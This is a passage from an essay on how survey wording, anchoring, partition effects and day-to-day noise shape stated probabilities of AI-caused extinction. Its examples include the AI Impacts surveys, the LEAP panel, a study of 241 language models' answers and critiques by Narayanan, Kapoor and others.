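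AI Impacts words this question in three ways and randomly assigns each researcher one wording. In a separate question, all the researchers divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace's October 2025 reply to criticisms of the surveys, gives the wordings and the 2023 medians, which were all 5% or 10%.

| Outcome in the 2023 survey | Median |
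|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 5% |
| The long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% |

Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so the estimate for it should be no higher than the estimate for AI-caused extinction overall, but it is twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random to thousands of people, so the difference is unlikely to come from who answered.

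The gap between medians of 5% and 10% also looks larger than it is, because most people answer in round numbers. Suppose 49 out of 100 researchers say 10% or more and 51 say 5%. The median is 5%, but if two of the 51 switch to 10%, it doubles. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the question. In the 2024 survey, 51% did so when AI Impacts pooled the three extinction wordings. Researchers may have become more worried between the two rounds, but the doubling of the median greatly exaggerates the increase in how many answered at least 10%.

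The 100-year wording should also produce a lower answer than the one without a deadline, unless people expect all the risk to fall within a century. But the medians were the same. Researchers may expect that, or they may be giving a general impression of danger without thinking much about the date.

### Every task and every occupation

The wording made a bigger difference when AI Impacts asked how soon AI will match people. It asked some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when every occupation will be fully automatable. These are the dates by which the researchers, taken together, expected a 50% chance:

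| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be the same or earlier. Resistance from workers or regulators can't explain the gap, because the survey questions were about feasibility, not adoption. The instructions also excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

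*AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition*, a commentary on the 2023 results, notes that the researchers who ran the survey were puzzled too, and according to Portfolio.hu they still have no clear explanation. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and well defined, like a test that an AI system can pass, while "occupation" makes them think of a surgeon or a teacher dealing with whatever happens that day. People in the occupations group also considered particular jobs before answering, which may have reminded them of the hardest ones.

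The gap is much smaller for early dates. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and a 10% chance of every occupation being automatable by 2037. These dates are ten years apart, while the 50% dates are 69 years apart. Both groups thought very fast progress was possible, but they disagreed about how long slower progress would take.

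The wording affects headline numbers because many of them depend on when powerful AI will arrive. In the latest survey, answers to the question about tasks put the chance that AI will match people at everything by 2070 above 50%, while answers to the question about occupations put it below 50%. Carlsmith gave 65% to a similar claim, his first premise.

AI Impacts also varies the way it asks for dates. It asks some researchers for the year by which an event will be 10%, 50% or 90% likely, and others for the probability that it will happen within 10, 20 or 40 years. A consistent person's answers would fit the same probability curve either way, so any difference is a framing effect. People given fixed numbers of years have tended to expect slower progress. AI Impacts combines the two groups' answers so that neither format alone determines the result, but this doesn't show which format comes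 closer to what researchers believe.

### Does asking about extinction create the worry?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that merely asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea. A researcher who has never considered that AI might end humanity has to give a number in response to a question that treats it as a serious possibility.

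Grace mostly addresses who takes part in the survey. The invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest. Half of the respondents also saw questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. Among researchers who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%.

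This is good evidence that the 5% didn't come from a small group of worried researchers. It is weaker evidence against a framing effect, because wording is most likely to influence the answers of people who have hardly thought about a subject.

Grace also wrote that, to her knowledge, the effect in the "1 in X" survey had appeared only once. If someone believed the risk was 0.0001% and felt they had to enter a whole number, they would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. It is also hard to believe that the many researchers who wrote 10% or 50% all meant something tiny. If thinking about other rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, those who had thought a lot about advanced AI should have given lower numbers, but their estimates were similar or somewhat higher.

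Her point about the higher answers is convincing. A researcher who writes 50% might come down to 20% after seeing a list of rare events, but is unlikely to come down to 1 in 30 million. Her argument about rounding is less convincing, because a percentage format could influence people before they have a number to round. The comparison with people who had thought more about AI is hard to interpret, since researchers who already find the risk plausible have more reason to think about it.

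The impression a survey gives also depends on whether respondents have to give a probability. Portfolio.hu mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 43% said that AI causing a catastrophe in the next thirty years deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 83% said the same about AI spreading false information. Half gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. These results are compatible because the questions measure different things. A person can think AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity and still name misinformation as her main concern because she sees it every day. Quoting only some of these results could make researchers seem either calm or alarmed.

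### The panel's three futures

In November 2025 a dispute began over the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, with no option slower than "slow". In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It can also match a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and plan and book a family's week-long holiday.

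*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the survey's lowest scenario an extremely aggressive starting point. Its author wanted that scenario to describe AI that stagnated or improved only modestly, and thought that omitting this possibility could lead people to give higher answers.

One of the LEAP report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so "slow" also covered anything slower. Some people had told the institute that the slow scenario had already happened. Another commenter found that very hard to believe, and pointed out that the question mixed disagreements about what AI could already do with disagreements about the future. The author agreed that framing always matters and said LEAP was running its own tests of framing.

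Sceptics can logically choose the slow option if it only has to be the "best matching" one, but that doesn't show that the choice of scenarios had no effect. As the critic argued, nobody can measure the effect of wording from a single wording. The institute would need to give a random group a version with a stagnation scenario and compare their answers with those from the original version.

The discussion also exposed another mistake, in how the institute had announced its results. The survey had asked experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The institute reported these predicted vote shares as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

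Suppose Ana thinks there is a 25% chance of rapid progress and that everyone on the panel will recognise whether it happens. Averaged over the possibilities, she expects 25% of the panel to choose "rapid". Ben is certain that progress will be moderate but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid anyway, so he also answers 25%. If Ana gave the most likely vote share instead of the average, she would answer 0%.

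The report's author at first defended presenting the results as probabilities, arguing that people's predictions of one another's judgements can stand in for an answer that nobody can check directly. But the institute changed the report by early December, after another forum member, titotal, helped persuade it that this was an error. It also changed the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, which now describes the 23% as the share of panellists whom the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The panellists may have answered the question well, but the institute worded its report of their answers wrongly.

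### Numbers that people have just seen

One explanation for effects like these is *anchoring*, in which a number that someone has just considered pulls their estimate towards it. In the best-known experiment, described by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1974, people spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

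Everyone knew that the wheel had nothing to do with Africa, but a person could reasonably take the examples in the "1 in X" survey as a hint. If a researcher lists death by lightning before asking about extinction, it is natural to assume that the probability of extinction is in the same range. Following the hint isn't the same mistake as following the wheel, but in both cases the answer depends on something other than what the person knows about the subject.

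Interviewers who ask about p(doom) often mention a number first, as in the wheel experiment. *Newsnight*, for instance, quoted Hubinger's figure to Hinton before asking for his view. There is little sign that this changed his estimate, since the range he gave the *Guardian* a month later also started at 10%. But someone with no prior estimate will probably give a higher answer if asked "is it more than 10%?" than if asked "is it more than one in a million?".

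### Naming one way it could happen

The higher median for the question about losing control fits *support theory*, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. It says that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself, according to how much support comes to mind for it:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) is the support a person finds for A, and s(B) is the support for the alternative. Splitting a description into its parts, or *unpacking* it, usually increases its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others easier to imagine.

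Tversky and Koehler asked Stanford students about the cause of a randomly chosen death in the United States. One group gave natural causes an average probability of 58%. Other students judged the same category in three separate parts, giving 22% to heart disease, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, which adds up to 73%.

Suppose a researcher finds 1 unit of support for "AI causes extinction" and 19 for "it doesn't", so she answers 5%. If the words "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" bring 2 units of support to mind instead of 1, her answer becomes 2/(2 + 19), or about 9.5%. That increase is close to the difference between the medians in the AI Impacts survey. The theory allows a part to seem more likely than the whole if the part is easier to imagine.

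Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that unpacking can lower estimates instead of raising them when the listed examples are unusual, because people then focus on weak cases. A survey that illustrated AI catastrophe with a far-fetched story might therefore get lower answers than one with no examples. Unpacking the alternative can also lower estimates. Support theory predicts that people would give a lower p(doom) if a survey first listed several ways humanity might keep AI under control, even if they already knew everything on the list.

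### How many boxes there are

People with little idea how likely something is tend to start by spreading their probability evenly over the options they are given, then adjust. Their answers therefore depend on how the possibilities are divided, which psychologists call *partition dependence*.

In 2003, Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked people about the following week's weather in two ways. Some people judged the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day, which suggests two possibilities, that it will or that it won't. Others judged the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities, one for each day. The event was the same, but people gave higher probabilities in the first version.

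A simple model shows how this could affect estimates of AI risk. With n options, a person gives some weight λ to an even split and the rest to what she believes:

answer = λ × 1/n + (1 − λ) × belief

Suppose her belief is 2% and λ is 20%. If extinction is one of five options, she answers 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2%, which is 5.6%. If the only options are extinction and no extinction, she answers 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 2%, which is 11.6%.

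The AI Impacts surveys provide a rough test because they use both formats. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answers in 2016 were 20% for an extremely good long-run effect, 25% for good on balance, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad on balance and 5% for extremely bad. The first three are close to an even split, but the last is far from it. In 2023 the median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, the same as for the direct question about extinction or disempowerment. If respondents were strongly drawn to an even split, the direct question should have produced the higher median. "Extremely bad" is a somewhat wider category, which could hide a small effect, but a large one is unlikely for the typical researcher.

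An effect from the number of answer options is harder to rule out in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, where experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. An expert with no idea would give each level 20%. The two highest averages for catastrophic harm were close to that, at 21.5% and 21%. This may be a coincidence, and the experts clearly weren't just splitting their points evenly, since both averages fell sharply when the experts assumed more effort at prevention. Repeating the question with two levels below catastrophe instead of four would show how much the number of levels matters.

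Partition dependence may also describe the complaint about LEAP better than anchoring does. The predicted vote shares were 28% for slow, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid. Adding a stagnation scenario, as the critic suggests, would give people another option to assign points to, and "slow" would no longer be the lowest. This would probably change the results even if the panellists' beliefs stayed the same, and neither set of options would be neutral.

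### When 50% means "no idea"

Some people who say 50% mean that an event is as likely as not, but others mean that they don't know. In 1999, Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed that surveys often get far too many answers of exactly 50%, and that these are more common when people write a percentage in a blank space than when they mark a printed scale. Interviewers for a large American study of ageing later asked people who gave themselves a 50% chance of living to 75 whether they meant that the chances were equal or that they were unsure. Most said they were unsure.

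Answers of 50% that mean "no idea" have little effect on a median but can greatly raise a mean. If 90 people out of 100 say 5% and the other ten say 50% because they have no idea, the median is 5% and the mean is 9.5%. Leaving out those ten lowers the mean to 5%. The mean of 18.3% in the latest AI Impacts survey could include some answers like this. Grace's argument that high answers can't be confused attempts to write tiny numbers doesn't rule this out, because a person who writes 50% to mean "no idea" isn't trying to write a tiny number.

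Some people answer 50% when they have no idea. Someone who does this for each premise in a chain of six, rather than for the whole question, ends up with an estimate of 1.6% and appears in a table of estimates as an optimist. A survey could separate the two meanings of 50% by asking everyone who gives that answer whether they think the chances are equal or are simply unsure.

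## How much does a person's number change from day to day and from setting to setting?

A person can give different numbers for the same question. When Christiano published his list of outcomes in 2023, he warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, usually without having considered new evidence in between. He told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures".

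Moving from 50% to 66% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:1 to about 2:1. Moving from 1% to 2% also roughly doubles them. By this measure, someone who wavers between 1% and 2% changes as much as Christiano did between the first two days of his example, though hardly anyone would notice. Moving from 33% to 66% multiplies the odds by about four, as does moving from 1% to just under 4%.

Half a significant figure has no standard meaning, but one reading fits Christiano's example. With one significant figure, a person can choose from nine values, from 10% to 90%. With half a figure, they can choose from three, the square root of nine, such as 33%, 50% and 66%. On that reading, the gap between his 22% for AI takeover and his 20% for most humans dying is too small to mean anything. Even the gap between 22% and his 46% for an irreversibly damaged future, a factor of three in odds, is smaller than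 the swing in his example. But the damaged futures include AI takeover, so on any one day he has to give them at least as high a probability as takeover. Comparing two answers that someone gave on the same day is safer than comparing answers from different days.

One reader suggested treating each day's answer as a random draw around an underlying credence, and reporting the average and the range. Christiano would then report 50%, usually between 33% and 66%. That is more informative than a single day's answer, but the range would measure only how much his answers vary. Someone who said 1% every day would have a range of zero and could still be badly wrong.

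### Asking the same person twice

*Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgement of the same question on different occasions, without new evidence. The term comes from *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. In a summary of the book, Sibony and Sunstein distinguish it from two kinds of difference between people. Some judges are harsher than others in general (level noise), and each judge is harsher about particular offences or defendants (pattern noise). Occasion noise occurs within one judge, who may decide the same case differently on a day when she is tired or in a hurry.

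Social Science Space's *Daniel Kahneman on Noise* (2021) describes fingerprint analysts who call the same print a match on one occasion and inconclusive on another. The change is noise if the analyst had only the print to look at both times, but not if he had learned something else about the case. Researchers can't detect noise in a single judgement, so they have to ask the same question at least twice.

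*Measuring subjective survival expectations* (de Bresser, 2019) compared the survival probabilities that the same Dutch respondents gave in two surveys in the same month. The correlation between their answers was 0.5 to 0.7, and only 20% of the probabilities were identical. An earlier version of the paper, *Test-retest reliability of subjective survival expectations*, adds that up to 61–77% were consistent after allowing for rounding. Part of the difference comes from the format, because one survey used a scale from 0 to 10 and the other a scale from 0 to 100. Still, most answers changed within a month, even though people know far more about their own health than anyone knows about future AI.

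Experienced people also change their estimates. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, paid seven software professionals to estimate how many hours each of 60 programming tasks would take. Six of the tasks appeared twice, a month or more apart, hidden among the others. On average, the higher estimate was 71% above the lower one. One professional estimated 8 hours for a task and later 25 hours for the same task, and each of the seven at least doubled or halved one of their estimates.

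Seven people are too few for a precise figure, but the study shows why consistency is a poor guide to accuracy. The professional whose estimates changed least, typically by 11%, had typically been off by 81% in an earlier experiment that compared estimates with the time the work took.

If a person's answers vary at random, their average should be more accurate than a single answer. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this in 2008 with eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked for a second, different guess, either immediately or three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment with 611 students in *Measuring the crowd within again*. The table shows the average squared error, where lower is better.

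| Experiment | Time between guesses | First guess | Second guess | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | None | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | Three weeks | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | None | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | Three weeks | 517 | 589 | 467 |

The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess every time, with a squared error 8–18% below that of the first guess. In the original experiment, waiting three weeks roughly doubled this gain. Steegen and colleagues found almost no extra gain from waiting when they compared the average with the first guess, but they did find one when they compared it with the second. Both experiments asked for a *different* second guess, so they can't show how much people's guesses vary without that instruction.

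van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, had a more natural test. A Dutch casino chain let visitors guess the number of objects in a giant champagne glass for a share of €100,000, and many people guessed more than once. The data cover about 1.2 million guesses over three years. When people entered two guesses together, the correlation between them was above 0.8, but it fell to about 0.5 when several weeks had passed. Averaging two guesses reduced the squared error by 16–18% in the first case and about 30% in the second. Some of the change over the weeks may have been learning, since players could talk to one another.

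But averaging a person's repeated guesses can remove only the random part of their error. Van Dolder and van den Assem found that the lasting differences between people had about twice the variance of the random variation within each person. Averaging unlimited guesses from one person was therefore about as accurate as averaging single guesses from one and a half people, or from about two if the person also improved with practice.

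The same limit applies to an average of Christiano's answers. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on cancer treatment, gives the book's formula for error:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose someone with all the available evidence would say 20%. The answers 33%, 50% and 66% are then 13, 30 and 46 points too high, for a mean squared error of 1,062. Their average is about 30 points too high, for a squared error of 880. Averaging would remove the day-to-day variation but reduce the squared error by only 17%.

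### One question to 241 language models

A person who is asked the same question repeatedly will usually remember her last answer. A language model starts each new conversation without that memory, so its last answer can't influence the next. On 6 November 2026, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models an AI Impacts question about extinction or similar disempowerment. He asked each model five times at every reasoning setting it offered, from no reasoning to the maximum.

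The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among AI researchers who answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%. The answers therefore varied much less between models than between researchers, but each model's answer also changed when the question was repeated. Kauk calculated a reliability of 0.54 for a single run, so only about half of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and settings, and the rest came from differences between repeated runs.

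The usual formula for the reliability of an average of *k* answers, where *r* is the reliability of one, shows how much repetition helps:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r) = 5 × 0.54 / (1 + 4 × 0.54) = 0.85

These figures imply that one model's answers typically varied by roughly four percentage points either side of its average. A model that averaged 10% might give 6% in one run and 14% in the next, which multiplies the odds by about two and a half, a change comparable to the swings in Christiano's example. The models' reasons varied too, with the main cause of disaster differing between runs in 28% of the combinations of model and setting.

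Language models, as people normally use them, can answer the same question differently each time because the software chooses each word partly at random. Sibony and Sunstein describe algorithms as free of noise because the same input should always produce the same output, but that doesn't hold for language models used this way. An article that quotes a chatbot's p(doom) from one conversation is reporting one of the numbers the chatbot could have given.

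The 0.85 doesn't mean that 10% is a good estimate. The models' training data probably included the question and published answers to it, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or similar sources. Kauk considers the answers unlikely to be independent judgements, so the agreement of 241 models on 10% may mostly reflect one average of human opinion. He also used only one English prompt, so repeated runs can show how stable the answers to that prompt are, but not whether another wording would change them.

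### Morning and afternoon

Harvard Kennedy School's description of the book *Noise* gives the example of a doctor or judge who decides differently in the morning and the afternoon. The most famous evidence comes from a 2011 study by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso, who analysed 1,112 rulings by eight judges in Israeli parole hearings. The judges ruled for about 65% of prisoners at the start of a session, almost none by the end, and about 65% again after a food break.

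Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the cases wasn't random. The parole boards tried to finish one prison's cases before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who usually lose, tended to come last. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had a lawyer. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break would seem to become harsher even if hunger and tiredness had no effect on them. Tiredness may still have some effect, but these objections make it unlikely that it alone explains a fall in favourable rulings from 65% to almost nothing.

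Stock analysts' forecasts are closer to AI risk estimates. In 2019 David Hirshleifer and colleagues reported that analysts' earnings forecasts become less accurate as they issue more of them in a day. The later forecasts are also more likely to be round numbers, to stay close to other analysts' forecasts, or to repeat the analyst's own previous figure. Analysts have some choice over which company to deal with first, so the companies they leave until last may differ in other ways.

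If tiredness affects estimates of AI risk in the same way, it could make them look steadier. A researcher answering her tenth survey question of the evening might write 10% because she wrote it last year, or because her colleagues give that number. But neither study measured p(doom) or anything like it, and analysts soon learn whether their earnings forecasts were right, unlike people estimating AI risk. A survey could test the effect by randomly assigning people to answer in the morning or the evening.

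### An hour in a lecture hall

The setting can also change an answer by giving people new arguments, or by making some answers more comfortable to give. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

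About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in matching anonymous surveys before and after. They gave the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each range to calculate the mean, which rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

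| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised | Unchanged | Lowered | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

Occasion noise alone should lower about as many people's answers as it raises. If noise caused all six decreases, it probably caused about six increases too, which leaves 23 increases for the event to explain. The table is also consistent with people having learned something, since those who knew the arguments least changed most. The drop among experts is based on two people and could easily be chance.

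The survey can't show whether people raised their estimates because of what they learned or because of social pressure. People who have just heard a speaker warn of extinction may feel that a higher number is expected of them, even in an anonymous poll. Average confidence also rose, from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker can make listeners more confident whether or not his arguments are good.

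The survey also had no comparison group that heard a sceptic or a talk on something else. The speaker and the moderator ran the survey themselves, and the audience had chosen to attend. The results are good evidence that an hour in one room can change what people say by several points, but they don't show what the same people would say a month later.

### Telling noise from learning

A coherent person can sometimes predict which way her number will probably move. Many people believe she can't, because she would already have moved, but *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives a counterexample. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will tell her, is 99% sure that her credence will rise. The rise would be only one point, and there is a 1% chance of a 99-point fall, so the average change she expects is zero, as coherence requires.

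One of his examples, which he owes to Katja Grace, is closer to AI risk. A boat is heading down a river, and a passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, she thinks it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her, so her risk of death is 8%. After a mile, she will see a sign if there is no waterfall. She should expect, with 80% confidence, to see no sign and become more worried:

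0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 0% = 8%

Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive, and will probably be safe, is in a similar position. She can reasonably expect her estimate of the risk to rise as AGI approaches, but in this example only from 8% to 10%. If it rose to 50%, either something would have surprised her or her original 8% would have been wrong.

The same rule applies to the Harvard audience. Anyone attending a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* knows which side the speaker will take. Suppose a listener starts at 50% and thinks there is an 80% chance that the talk will raise her to 57%. She should then expect to fall to 22% if it doesn't, because the speaker's best arguments would have turned out to be weak. The 29 rises and six falls don't prove that the audience broke this rule, because they all heard the same talk and it may have been better than they expected. If audiences moved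 towards the speaker at event after event, whichever side he took, that would be much stronger evidence of a mistake.

A record of one person's answers can help separate noise from learning. If her underlying belief never changes and each answer is that belief plus a random error, a lower answer will probably follow an unusually high one. The changes therefore tend to reverse, with a correlation of −0.5 between each change and the next. If she is learning and her credences are coherent, one change doesn't help predict the average size or direction of the next.

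The size of the changes is also informative. Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin have shown how much a coherent person's beliefs should move in total. If she starts at probability p and eventually finds out the answer, the squares of all her changes along the way should add up, on average, to:

p × (1 − p)

Someone at 50% should expect the squares of their changes to add up to 0.25 by the time they know the answer for certain. In Christiano's example, the changes from 50% to 66% and from 66% to 33% give 0.16² + 0.33², or about 0.13, so two days would account for more than half of the expected total. A rare week of dramatic news could justify that, but if it happened regularly, most of the movement would have to be noise, as Christiano said it was.

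### Gut feeling and abstract belief

Carlsmith was mostly concerned with a different mistake, in which people accept an argument in the abstract but react only when they see its subject up close. He heard about AI risk in 2013 and came to take it seriously, yet it didn't feel real to him. In 2023 he read a paper about 25 artificial characters living in a simulated town, and felt more inclined to think that our own world is a simulation. This was a gut reaction to news he already had, since a friend had told him months earlier that such things were coming and he hadn't doubted it.

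He shows how this can distort a p(doom) with an example about GPT-6, which didn't exist when he wrote. Someone thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". Imagining it from a distance, she puts the risk of doom at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, for a total of 18%. But if she met such a system, she would be frightened and say 50%. Using that figure gives 42%:

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

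If she trusts the judgement she would make after seeing GPT-6, she should say 42% now. Otherwise, she would agree today to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. She now thinks the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, but she would value it at $50 when the time came.

Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake with his own 5%. He gave a 65% chance that the systems he was worried about would arrive by 2070, so his 5% implied a risk of only about 8% if they did. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant when he encountered such a system.

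He also says a person should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that her credence will become x times as high. If someone at 1% thought she had a 20% chance of later reaching 10%, that possibility alone would make her expected future credence at least 2%, which is above her current 1%. The limit also applies to drops from near certainty, so someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should think there is at most a 1% chance that she will ever fall to 99% or below.

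People have to judge whether to trust a feeling they expect to have later. A person with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate beforehand. Carlsmith trusts his future self more about AI because he will have seen more by then. He adds that anyone who does this must also be willing to lower their estimate if powerful AI turns out to be less frightening in person.

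He also warns against applying the mathematics too strictly to numbers that people make up on the spot. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato might say one in 10⁵⁰, then change it to one in 10⁴⁰, and it would be silly to accuse her of an astonishing change of mind. If she decides that an old estimate was too low, she should correct it, even if the correction is large enough to make her earlier estimates look incoherent.

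Carlsmith reports the same swings as Christiano. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for disaster sounds oddly specific. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If she is right, averaging several days' answers should help, because each draws on a different part of the same evidence. Someone could also write down all the considerations and reread the whole list before giving each number. If the answers still swung as widely, forgetting would be an unlikely explanation.

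## How much weight can a stated probability bear?

Someone who gave the same p(doom) every day, however the question was worded, could still be guessing. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments shouldn't base policy on these guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, and that a number doesn't count as one. If they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act on it without asking for their evidence. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't object to such forecasts as research or to companies using them.

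### No past cases, no theory and no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a number to a sceptic. One is to count past cases, as car insurers do. An insurer's estimate might vary by 20% depending on which drivers it uses for comparison, but that is accurate enough for setting prices. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main unknowns.

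A forecaster could also derive a probability from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests helps them work out how large an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. Some forecasters estimate how much computing power human-level AI will need by comparing it with the brain, but even a correct estimate wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the AI.

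Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record on elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something as different as an AI catastrophe. They add that ordinary scoring barely penalizes overestimating rare events. Suppose one forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better using the logarithmic score, and about a trillion using the Brier score, another common measure.

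Checking only the events that the second forecaster put at 1% would reveal the mistake much sooner. Their true probabilities average 0.5%, so out of 2,000 of them, about 10 would happen instead of the 20 that the forecasts imply. A very large tournament could collect that many questions about rare events. It would show who exaggerates small risks in general, but Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that AI catastrophe is unlike any of the events in the tournament.

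They also suspect that the published numbers are too high. The logarithmic score infinitely penalizes anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, so they think a forecaster with a wide range of estimates has a reason to report the higher end. But as they say in a footnote, the score rewards reporting the mean of the range, which is the right figure for the probability of a catastrophe.

Sempere's *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* extends the worry about who makes the forecasts to the arguments behind them. A small community has worked for years on the case that AI is dangerous, while people who find that case absurd usually work on something else. The arguments for danger may therefore look better than they would if equally capable people had worked as long on the other side. Sempere, a forecaster who puts the risk of doom at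 about 10%, thinks this is a good reason to distrust estimates of 70% or 80%, though it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong.

### A hunch with a percent sign

Hubinger's statement in September 2026 revived the dispute. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that an agreed method of calculation wouldn't help because there is no data to put into it, and that averaging many people's hunches only produces another hunch. In her view, people believe a well-known expert's figure because of the expert's reputation. She also argues that talk of extinction distracts from harm that AI is already doing, and cites a public database of more than 1,600 incidents, including scams that used faked videos and a self-driving car that hit a child.

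Shendruk is right that pooling can't correct an error that everyone shares. Her point about distraction concerns what people should pay attention to, so it would hold even if 10% were accurate. She also shortens Hubinger's ten years to "by 2030".

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, accepts that credences help people compare and update their beliefs, but objects to announcing them in public. He argues that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, will assume it is an expert estimate based on evidence, like an epidemiologist's. He thinks people in Hubinger's position should explain what could go wrong and leave out the number.

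Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the same misunderstanding. Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology. Outsiders hear it as if Boeing's head of safety had said that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

### Can people do without the numbers?

Defenders of stated probabilities mostly accept that nobody can calculate them from data. They argue that the alternatives are worse.

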